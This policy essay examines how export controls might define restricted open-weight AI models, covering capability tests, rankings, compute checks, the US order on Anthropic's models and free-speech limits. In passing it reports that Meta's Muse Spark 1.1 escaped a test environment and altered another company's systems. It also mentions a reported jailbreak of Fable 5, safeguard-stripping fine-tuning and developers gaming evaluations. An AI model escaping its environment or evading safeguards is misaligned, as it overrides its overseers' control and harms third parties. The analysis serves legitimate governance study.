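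An export rule needs both questions, because the second covers only marginal risk, which Wallace and colleagues agree is not enough by itself.

The comparison with other open models was uneven because OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss. This understates what attackers could already do and, if anything, overstates the risk that gpt-oss added. Other shortcuts may have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training dataset was small and included no real undiscovered software flaws, the tools were simple, and the team did not restore the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. OpenAI also set the danger level, ran most of the tests and decided to release the model. A regulator could copy the method, but would want someone other than the developer to do at least one of these jobs.

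### Government tests of newer open models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now run their own tests on leading open models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the open model was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

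In one of AISI's tests, a model attempts a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Moonshot's Kimi K3 step 17, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network has no active defenders, and nothing happens to an attacker who sets off an alarm, so the results show an ability to attack small, badly protected systems rather than well-guarded ones.

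Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new networks with stronger security, although neither model completed the institute's hardest network. The open model refused none of the tasks. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42.

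These tests were less aggressive than OpenAI's. CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place, and AISI says its summer set-up probably understated the open models' abilities slightly because it made no special effort to improve their performance. This gentler testing may not matter much for hacking, since GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-writing tasks and hostile training had barely improved gpt-oss's skill.

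In biology, by contrast, refusals hid much of what gpt-oss could do. CAISI put sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2 but scored only whether it complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. The results show that GLM-5.2 was more willing to answer than American models, but not how much it could help someone make a pathogen. A drafter could therefore accept an ordinary test for a cyber rule, at least for models that rarely refuse, but should insist on testing after hostile fine-tuning for a biological one.

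### Where to set the danger level

A capability rule needs a clear threshold, and a phrase like "meaningful help to novices" doesn't supply one. A test score is more definite, but it can vary between evaluations. CAISI's report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The joint report two weeks later gave it 24%. With a limit of 22%, the model would have been legal to export based on the first score and restricted based on the second.

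Small samples make capability tests less reliable. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate between under 1% and about 45%. More attempts would narrow that range cheaply. AISI estimated that one run on the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, so 100 runs would cost about $4,600.

Even with enough money for testing, a drafter has to decide which ability matters. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's estimate that the model is eight months behind in general ability. On short hacking tasks, AISI found the same model comparable to a closed one only five months older, but on the simulated network it did worse than a closed model seven months older. A rule meant to keep attack tools from criminals should use the hacking tests, and the drafter still has to choose between measuring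 skill at single tasks and the ability to complete a long attack.

The government also has to decide whether to publish the test. If it does, developers know the limit in advance, but they can train a model to do badly on those questions. A secret test is harder to game, but developers can't be sure what the limit is. One workable arrangement is to publish the type of task, the attacker's budget and the pass mark, keep the tasks themselves secret, and offer developers an official test before release.

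### Cost and timing

A developer learns the result of a capability evaluation only after paying to train the model, and then has a strong incentive to dispute it. Fine-tuning the model as an attacker would adds to the cost of testing. At the budget OpenAI assumed, testing 100 models a year would cost at least $100 million in computing, not including pay for biologists. No government can require that for every uploaded model, so a cheap first filter, such as training compute, has to select the models to test.

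The official results have also tended to arrive late.

| Open model | Released | Weights public | Official results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 16 June | 8 July |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Planned by 27 July | 23 July |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | November | 8 December |

CAISI published its verdict on GLM-5.2 when the model had already been available to download for 22 days. The Kimi K3 results came out four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, because Moonshot first offered the model as a hosted service. But the two institutes called that assessment preliminary. The hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and they used only ExploitBench to estimate the model's overall hacking ability.

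Developers often host a model before publishing its weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, according to NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI. A rule could build on this practice by requiring a fixed period of hosted service, say 30 days, before a developer publishes the weights of a model above the compute filter. Hostile fine-tuning would still require access to the weights, so the developer would have to lend them to the evaluators or do the training under supervision. A company in Beijing is unlikely to do either for the US government.

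### A place in the world's top ten

China's draft would restrict a model that ranks in the global top ten at the time of export, based on public evaluations, usage or similar measures. Though DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the draft's restrictions as more clearly defined, this part of the definition makes it hard for a developer to plan, because its model's rank depends on what rivals release.

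Suppose a developer expects its model to rank seventh when training ends, and competitors release a better model every three weeks. After 12 weeks the model ranks eleventh, and its rank no longer makes a licence necessary. The developer can apply for a licence or wait, but the wait will be longer if better models come out more slowly than expected. A private sale is harder to plan than an open release, because the rank may change between signing the contract and delivering the model. The developer can check the rankings on the day it uploads an open model.

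A model can also move up a ranking without changing. When Anthropic switched off two of its models worldwide in June 2026, models below both in a ranking by current use would have risen two places. Under a top-ten rule, an American order could therefore have brought a Chinese model under Chinese export restrictions.

Like a relative compute threshold, a rank test adjusts automatically and keeps the number of restricted models small. But it suits only a government concerned with the most advanced models, because a model that can help design a virus is just as dangerous after it drops from tenth place to eleventh.

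### How a ranking can mislead

The order of models depends on the test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on two of three mathematics competitions and 19 points lower on a private test of software engineering. All five models in the comparison scored at least 95% on the mathematics, so small differences decided their order. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a one-paragraph prompt that Z.ai supplied, so leaving out the prompt could have put the model last.

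Developers' own claims are no more reliable. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own private test, whose questions could not have leaked into training data. A developer can also submit one model for testing and release another. In April 2025, Meta reached second place on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, with a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked around 32nd when LMArena tested it.

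Companies have so far gamed leaderboards to make their models look better. An export rule based on capability would give some of them a reason to make their models look worse, which is easier. A developer could leave out a prompt that improves the model's score, keep the model off leaderboards until its weights are public, or release a slightly weaker version first and improve it later. Usage figures are especially unreliable for open models because nobody can measure how much people use private copies.

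If a government wants a rank test anyway, it has to specify which ranking, date and exact model version count. It must also decide whether a company's variants share one place. If five versions of one model each take a place on a top-ten list, they fill half of it and push out four rival models.

### The order on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Naming a model removes any doubt about whether the restriction applies to it. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific Chinese customers. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented in breadth, covering every foreign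 national in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. That regulation is an odd basis for an order that also applied to Canadians, and the letter did not specify what military-intelligence use was of concern.

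The letter also gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government's account came from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way round Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) that could make a cyber weapon work. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

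Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. The company still complied and switched both models off worldwide.

Outsiders could not check either account, but the government's choice of target is hard to explain by capability alone. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills. The news site CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the administration to "Free Fable". Senator Mark Warner questioned whether security or hostility to Anthropic motivated the order. Under a capability test, even a poor one, officials would have had to say what the two models could do that others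 couldn't.

The Commerce Department restored access in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. His letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), lifted the licence requirement for listed organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June, 18 days after the original order, the department lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 following a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

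Such a partial return isn't possible once a model's file is published. The reason behind the order also suits open models poorly. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new frontier model. The same standard would forbid every capable open-weight model, because users can always remove the safeguards.

Critics also said that restricting American models would drive customers to Chinese open ones. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) names Coinbase and Shopify among the companies using such models. These companies chose them largely to cut costs, so their choice is weak evidence about the order's effect. The later tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro are more informative, because it matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks and anyone could download it in November, five months after the order. Even if the restriction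 on Mythos 5 had stayed in force, it would have given defenders only those five months.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

The order treated letting a foreigner use Mythos 5 or Fable 5 as an export, although the weights never left Anthropic's servers. Inside the United States, the deemed export rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that answering a user's question releases neither. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that potential access to technology was not by itself a release. It has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

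The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could distil the models from their answers. The essay compares this to ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country don't cover that version. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't make every chat a controlled release.

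Under another theory, the models' answers are the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyber weapon might qualify. Rozenshtein finds this arguable, but it would support a control on dangerous answers, whereas the letter restricted the models as a whole. The House evidently saw a gap in the law, since it passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access.

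### Could a letter stop an open release?

The legal argument is easier to make for weights. Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are the technology itself. An "is informed" letter issued before publication could plausibly require a licence to send the weights to a foreign company. The letter would also keep the weights from the developer's own foreign staff, some of whom may be best able to make the model safer.

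Its power to stop a public upload is much less certain. A developer could argue that the letter restricts only private transfers, since the exclusion for published material has also covered the act of publishing. The rule on military-intelligence users does little to help the government here, because an upload has no particular recipient. Interim controls on emerging technology look like a better basis, but BIS would probably still need an exception to the exclusion.

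Even if the law allows officials to restrict a model by letter, they have to learn about the model, judge it dangerous and send the letter before the developer uploads it. They can do this reliably only if developers must notify them in advance. A letter to an American company also has no effect on models from Moonshot or Z.ai.

A name identifies a hosted service more exactly than it identifies open weights. "Claude Mythos 5" refers to something that only Anthropic runs, but a developer can change a few weights in a restricted open model and publish the new file under another name. The order would therefore need to cover models derived from the named one and define how much change makes a new model.

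### The August 2026 review

By early August 2026, the Trump administration had drawn up a voluntary safety review for new frontier models that excluded open models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes the exemption as covering open models made by US companies. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, understands it to cover Chinese ones as well. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders can't tell which reading is right.

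MacCarthy traces the exclusion partly to a campaign by the chip company Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. They were responding to officials who had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. They argued that open models let small companies compete and adapt AI to specialised work. MacCarthy accepts this as a reason not to ban open models in general, but thinks it doesn't justify leaving them unexamined.

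Defenders of the exclusion also say that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can strip them out in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too. That is true, but the developer of a closed model can notice the attempt and cut off the account. As the gpt-oss study suggests, a better answer is to review open models anyway, but test what they can do once the safeguards are gone.

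The exclusion also creates a loophole. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a badly configured test environment and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. On MacCarthy's reading, that plan alone would exempt the newer model from review, although Meta could not withdraw the published weights if something went wrong.

The hardest objection to testing concerns what to do when an open model fails. MacCarthy wants such models banned, and argues that a ban would work reasonably well because most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on large American cloud services, which US law can reach. That is probably right for ordinary companies. But a criminal group can get the file from a foreign site or a file-sharing network and run it on its own machines, so a ban after publication is least effective against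 the people it is meant to stop. A review before publication could prevent this, but only for developers who are required to submit to it.

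## Checking the facts and surviving a court challenge

The June 2026 order barred only foreigners, but Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. A definition of restricted models can fail in the same way if it depends on something the developer can't establish before release. Officials also need a way to check the developer's answer. In the United States, the rule must also survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

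### Checking training compute

The developer has the best records. Its training software logs how many tokens the model processed, and its design files give the number of active parameters, so it can apply the 6 × N × D formula. The cloud provider or data centre has separate records of how many chips the developer used and for how long. Those give a second estimate:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

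Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training work, often 30% to 50% in large runs.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1-405B to compare the two methods of estimating training compute. The model's size and its 15.6 trillion training tokens give 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta also reported about 30.8 million hours of use on Nvidia H100 chips, which have a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, roughly what Meta reported, the total is 4.4 × 10^25, about 16% more. An inspector with both sets of records could therefore catch a developer who reported half the true figure, but not one who understated it by 10%.

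Estimates are less accurate when the inspector has to guess the utilisation. DeepSeek reported that pretraining its V3 model took about 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s. These chips run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the work. An inspector who assumed the chips ran at 40% of their 8-bit peak would estimate 7.6 × 10^24 operations. The formula, using the model's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, gives 3.3 × 10^24.

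An outsider may not know how many chips a company used or how long the training run lasted. Suppose an analyst believes that a company used 15,000 to 25,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, for 70 to 110 days at 30% to 45% utilisation. The total could be anywhere from 2.7 × 10^25 to 1.07 × 10^26 operations, so the analyst can't tell whether the model crossed a threshold of 10^26. Satellite images and electricity use can help the analyst estimate how many chips a site has, but not which model those chips trained.

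Open weights make training compute easier to check because anyone can count the model's active parameters. A model with 50 billion active parameters would need about 330 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations in pretraining, so many that an inspector could rule it out without seeing any logs. The inspector couldn't use the weights to set a similar limit on the compute used for reinforcement learning or for generating synthetic data.

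### Evidence of purpose

A developer's purpose in building a model cannot be measured. The evidence of that purpose is in project proposals, customer contracts, internal messages and the code used to reward the model during training, and the developer holds nearly all of it. Outsiders see the advertising, the licence and the model card, a description of the model that developers usually publish with the weights.

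American courts already judge the purpose of products in cases about drug equipment. A federal law forbids selling items "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs, and lists evidence a court may consider, including instructions, advertising, the item's share of the seller's business, and whether it has legitimate uses. In *Posters 'N' Things v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court read "primarily intended" to refer to the item's likely use rather than the seller's private intent. A purpose test for AI could include a similar list of evidence.

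Training records should count for more than advertising. A start-up may call an ordinary model "military-grade" to impress investors, and a company that built a targeting system can omit military use from its marketing. Neither is likely to fake months of training code. Drafters should be careful with tests of how well a model writes malware, though, because they may show that the developer wanted that skill or that it was checking for danger before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If officials treated such tests as proof of a forbidden purpose, developers would stop running them.

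### Proving what a model was trained on

A developer can record where each dataset came from, what licence covered it, how the developer filtered it and how often the model trained on it. It can also compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the developer lodged the hashes with a regulator during training, the regulator could later confirm that the files had not been edited since, but not that the developer had declared all of them.

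Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a stronger check in 2023. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data used between them. An inspector then repeats some stretches of training to see whether each leads from one saved copy to the next. The difficulty is the amount of compute this takes. If a developer hid listed data in 5 of 100 stretches, an inspector who repeated 10 chosen at random would use a tenth of the original training compute and have only about a 42% chance of picking at least one of the five.

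An outsider without the developer's records has to test the model itself. Membership inference methods check whether a model predicts a particular text unusually well, which suggests that it was trained on that text. In 2024, Duan and colleagues tested several of these methods on language models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that the methods did barely better than guessing in most settings. Large models train on so much text, and on most of it so few times, that one document has little detectable effect.

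Testing for a whole dataset works better. Oren and colleagues showed in 2023 how to do this using the order of its entries. A model that has never seen the dataset should assign the published order no higher a probability than a random one. If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than all of 99 random shuffles, there is only a 1% probability that this happened by chance. The method worked with sets of about 1,000 entries that appeared only a few times in the training data. It needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each text, which anyone can get from an open model. But a developer can defeat the test by shuffling the entries before training.

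If a model reproduces a long passage from a secret document word for word, it almost certainly trained on a copy of that text. Failure to reproduce the passage proves very little. An outsider can therefore sometimes show that a developer's declaration is false, but can hardly ever confirm that it is true.

### Developers abroad or anonymous

A US official can't demand training logs from a company in Beijing that has no American business, or question or fine an anonymous uploader. A company may publish a technical report, but it chooses what to include. When Epoch AI has to estimate compute from benchmark scores, it is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model estimated at 5 × 10^25 could easily be above or below 10^26.

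| Fact | With the developer's records | From the published weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Exact | Exact |
| Training compute | Within roughly 10% to 20% | Often uncertain by a factor of two or more |
| Purpose | A judgement based on documents | Little evidence, except for narrow models |
| Training data | Good if the records are complete | Occasional proof that the model trained on listed data, almost never proof that it didn't |
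| Dangerous skill | Testable before release | Testable after release |

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. For a foreign or anonymous model, the obvious chokepoints are hosting sites and cloud companies. They can check the size of a file or compare it with a list of restricted models, but they cannot tell how the model was trained. A rule enforced through them therefore needs a test they can apply to the file itself.

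### Self-classification and its penalties

A developer that wrongly classifies its model as unrestricted and exports it without a licence breaks US export law. BIS can impose a civil penalty even for an honest mistake. In 2025 the maximum was about $374,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was higher. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from exporting. Companies that report their own mistakes usually receive smaller penalties. The regulations require exporters to keep records for five years.

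These penalties suit sales better than free downloads. Twice the price of a free model is zero, so only the fixed amount applies, and $374,000 is a negligible sum for a leading AI company. If each foreign download counts as a separate violation, however, 1,000 downloads could cost $374 million. Any rule covering open weights should specify whether an upload counts as one violation or many.

Asking BIS for an official classification helps most with a purpose test, where two honest people may read the same documents differently. It helps less with a compute threshold, because the developer already has better information than BIS about the compute used.

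### China's interim registration

Chinese law already requires some paperwork for almost any transfer of technology abroad. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* explains that exporters must register even technology that is neither prohibited nor restricted, though only after signing the contract.

Exporters of the technologies on the draft list have had to register in advance since 16 October 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's announcement covers exports already under way. It requires registration when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control, and in any other case the ministry specifies by notice. An open release fits best under licensing, since the developer publishes the weights with a licence that foreigners may use. The rule on foreign control would cover a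 takeover like Meta's attempt to buy Manus, even if nobody transferred any files.

The exporter declares its identity, the recipient and the recipient's country, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the export. It may combine several technologies in one filing only if they go to the same recipient at the same time. The main items listed in the announcement do not include training logs or dataset records, though the form may ask for more detail. The announcement also sets no penalty for failing to register. According to 玉渊谭天, the registration is meant to let the government know in advance what companies want to export. It works more as a survey than as a check on each developer's classification.

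DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the first reported filings within six days. Hong Kong-listed MiniMax told the stock exchange on 23 October that its registration covered the open release and overseas licensing of several recent and forthcoming models, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). So a company can register a model before releasing it, when it can hardly know whether the model will rank in the world's top ten at the time of export.

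In 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), the founder of an AI start-up that sells to businesses abroad said small companies had previously held back because they had to judge compliance for themselves. He expected the filings by DeepSeek and MiniMax to serve as a model for others. The filings can show other companies that the procedure works, but the reports don't reveal what the two companies declared, which list entries they registered under or whether officials checked anything. Both companies may have registered as a precaution, without deciding that any of their models met the definition.

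### The encryption cases

In the 1990s, the US government controlled exports of strong encryption software as if it were a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. In an April 2024 article for the legal site Lawfare, Rozenshtein recounts that the State Department refused permission for both the program and the paper describing it. Bernstein sued. The district court held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech. It also held that the licensing requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens.

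A panel of the federal appeals court in California agreed in 1999, objecting that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that the procedure had no firm time limit and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The panel limited its ruling to source code and did not decide whether the same reasoning covered object code, the version that computers run. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules and no final ruling followed, so the best-known decision in favour of publishing code is not a binding precedent.

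Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed book chapter containing such code but needed a licence for the electronic version. In 2000 another federal appeals court held in his case that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts may consider what the code does when someone runs it, and that national security can justify some restrictions.

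A year later, a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech, but held that the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. This precedent is more useful than either encryption case to a government that wants to restrict dangerous weights.

### Whether weights are speech

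Rozenshtein argued in the same article that weights differ from source code. A programmer can learn how Snuffle works by reading it, but nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) likewise treat weights as functional and sharing them as conduct rather than speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, yet they still class restrictions on open releases as an administrative prior restraint.

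Paradis took the opposite view in Lawfare in July 2024, arguing that large language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. The digital-rights group EFF, which challenged the encryption controls, sees the same constitutional concerns in restrictions on AI models. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* accepts that weights and outputs may have some First Amendment protection, but points out that a chatbot can give opinions that neither its user nor anyone at the company holds. Such outputs are hard to describe as one person's message to another.

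The case for treating weights as mere machinery seems stronger for a missile-guidance model than for a language model. But a court may not have to decide what weights are. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies partly on the public's right to receive information. An ordinary export rule still lets Americans get the product at home, but a rule that stops a public upload denies it to them too, so judges may see it as a restriction on domestic publication.

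### Which tests regulate content

American courts apply their most demanding test, strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict speech because of its subject or message. The government must show that such a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to content-neutral laws, the law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

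Of the three proxies, training data is the most open to the objection that the government is regulating content. A rule that restricts models trained on certain facts about viruses depends on the subject matter of the training data. Barthold argues that choosing training data is an editorial decision, like a newspaper's choice of articles, and cites *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision about how social media companies select posts. A rule limited to data from a secure facility is legally safer, because researchers can agree to restrictions as a condition of access.

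Whether a purpose test would survive a court challenge depends on the purpose. A restriction on models built to evade security software is less risky because it concerns what the software does, as in the DVD case. A restriction on models built to criticise a government or persuade voters would probably be struck down because it concerns ideas.

A compute threshold is the safest test against a First Amendment challenge because it applies equally to a model trained on poetry and one trained on malware. But a court could still strike it down. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink, even though the tax did not depend on what they printed. The tax singled out the press, and because the first $100,000 of paper and ink was exempt, only a few large newspapers paid it. AI developers could argue that a compute threshold likewise burdens a few large publishers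 through one of their inputs. The comparison is imperfect because the government can give a security reason for treating the largest models differently.

The government would have more trouble showing that the threshold fits the danger. A developer's lawyer could point out that a limit of 10^26 covers Grok 4 but misses Kimi K2.5, which is about equally capable. The threshold would be much easier to defend if crossing it required only a notice and a short test than if it prevented publication.

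Judges may defer more to the government when it cites national security. The Nation (2025) reported that the Supreme Court had upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it barred from US platforms. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but treated the law as content-neutral, because it was based on concern about a foreign adversary collecting Americans' data. But that law targeted foreign control of a company, not publication by Americans. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open weights.

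Making developers hand over records can also raise a free-speech problem. Courts used to be fairly lenient about laws that made businesses disclose facts. According to a Lawfare article on compelled disclosure, that leniency has been less certain since 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law on notices in crisis pregnancy centres. A confidential report of a compute total should be easier to defend than a public statement about a model's dangers, because it requires the company to state a fact rather than endorse an opinion.

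### Building protections into a licence

Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible advice for a drafter, because if the protections are missing and weights are speech, a court may strike down the whole system, possibly while a dangerous model is awaiting review. If weights turn out not to be speech, including the protections will have taken some staff time and court hearings.

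Older film censorship cases indicate what such protections would involve. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge, and it made the censor go to court and prove its case. The Court held in 2002 that content-neutral permits don't need all of these safeguards, but officials still need clear standards and applicants still need access to a court. Another advantage of a compute threshold is that it gives officials a clear standard.

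The Export Control Reform Act currently exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. Another Lawfare article explains that BIS can also impose a licence requirement immediately through an "is informed" letter, without first publishing a proposal for comment. The Center for American Progress wants the government to be able to restrict a model temporarily, but with mandatory disclosures, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

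For open weights, the default at the end of the review period matters most. If the licence is granted automatically after 30 days, a slow official can allow the permanent release of a dangerous model, but if the hold continues indefinitely, the government can suppress a model by doing nothing. A better rule would let the developer publish after 30 days unless the government has asked a judge to extend the hold. The judge would hear secret evidence in private.

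Removing the exclusion for published material would also remove an existing protection. The Harvard Law Review essay on the Anthropic order compares the exclusion to an exemption for informational materials in US sanctions law and says both reflect First Amendment values. A narrow exception to the exclusion for defined weights would be easier to defend in court than a general power to license publication.

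### Terms that leave a developer guessing

A US court can refuse to enforce a law that is too vague for an ordinary person to know what it forbids, or that lets officials enforce it as they please. Judges apply this rule more strictly when the law affects speech or carries criminal penalties. The US Constitution doesn't apply to a Chinese catalogue, but a company in Hangzhou still needs to know whether it must apply for a licence.

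The word "mainly" is probably not too vague on its own, since the Supreme Court accepted "primarily intended" in the drug-equipment case. But the law in that case also listed examples of forbidden items and the evidence courts could use. A rule on AI agents "mainly" used in sensitive settings needs similar detail, including whether to measure use by customers, tasks or revenue, and over what period.

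If a top-ten rule counts public evaluations, usage or "comparable measures", a developer whose model ranks sixth by usage and fourteenth on a benchmark can't tell whether the model is restricted. Nor can it tell whether downloads or revenue count as comparable measures. The drafter should name the measures and say which one prevails when they give different results. Some of the ministry's explanations have the same problem. According to its answers, published by the Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄, a restricted model could get an automatic licence if its developer deployed it abroad in settings where risk is "relatively controllable", such as the company's own cloud. A company that rents half its servers from a foreign provider would have to guess whether its cloud qualifies.

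Numerical thresholds can be vague too. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the 2023 US order set a threshold of 10^26 operations without making clear whether fine-tuning counted. California's vetoed bill was more specific. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, and it set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million for fine-tuning a covered model. It also based the cost on average market prices for cloud computing, so a company that owned its chips would know how to value their use.

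An unpublished standard is the hardest to comply with. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists questions left open because the US review framework was still unpublished in October, including which models are covered. In 2009, a federal appeals court threw out the conviction of a riflescope exporter in a case where officials had decided that the scopes were on the control list but had published neither the decision nor their reasons. The case suggests how judges might react if the government punished someone under an unpublished standard. A government that has to keep part of its test secret, such as the tasks in a hacking evaluation or a list of sensitive sites, can still give each developer a written answer before release and promise not to punish anyone who relies on it.

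## Combining the tests and applying them to real models

A small model built to design toxins falls below a compute threshold, and a purpose test does not cover a general model that has become good at hacking. A drafter can cover both models by combining several tests in one definition. The drafter then has to decide whether a model needs a licence when it meets any of the tests, only when it meets all of them, or only after a closer examination.

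### "Or", "and" and stages

Suppose again that developers publish 1,000 open models in a year and 5 of them are dangerous. A compute test flags 3 of the dangerous models and 20 harmless ones. A purpose test flags 3 dangerous models and 10 harmless ones. Two of the dangerous models and two of the harmless ones appear on both lists.

If the drafter joins the tests with "or", the rule restricts every model on either list, which is 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 dangerous models and 20 + 10 − 2 = 28 harmless ones. If the drafter joins them with "and", only the four models on both lists need a licence. A staged rule uses the tests only to select models for a full capability evaluation. Suppose 3 of the 4 dangerous models and 1 of the 28 harmless ones fail that evaluation.

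| Rule | Dangerous models restricted (of 5) | Harmless models restricted (of 995) | Full evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 3 | 20 | 0 |
| Purpose alone | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Compute or purpose | 4 | 28 | 0 |
| Compute and purpose | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Compute or purpose, then evaluation | 3 | 1 | 32 |

Changing "and" to "or" stops two more dangerous releases and blocks 26 more harmless ones. The change is worth making if the average dangerous release does more than 13 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. Releasing models that only make phishing emails slightly cheaper to write probably doesn't do that much harm.

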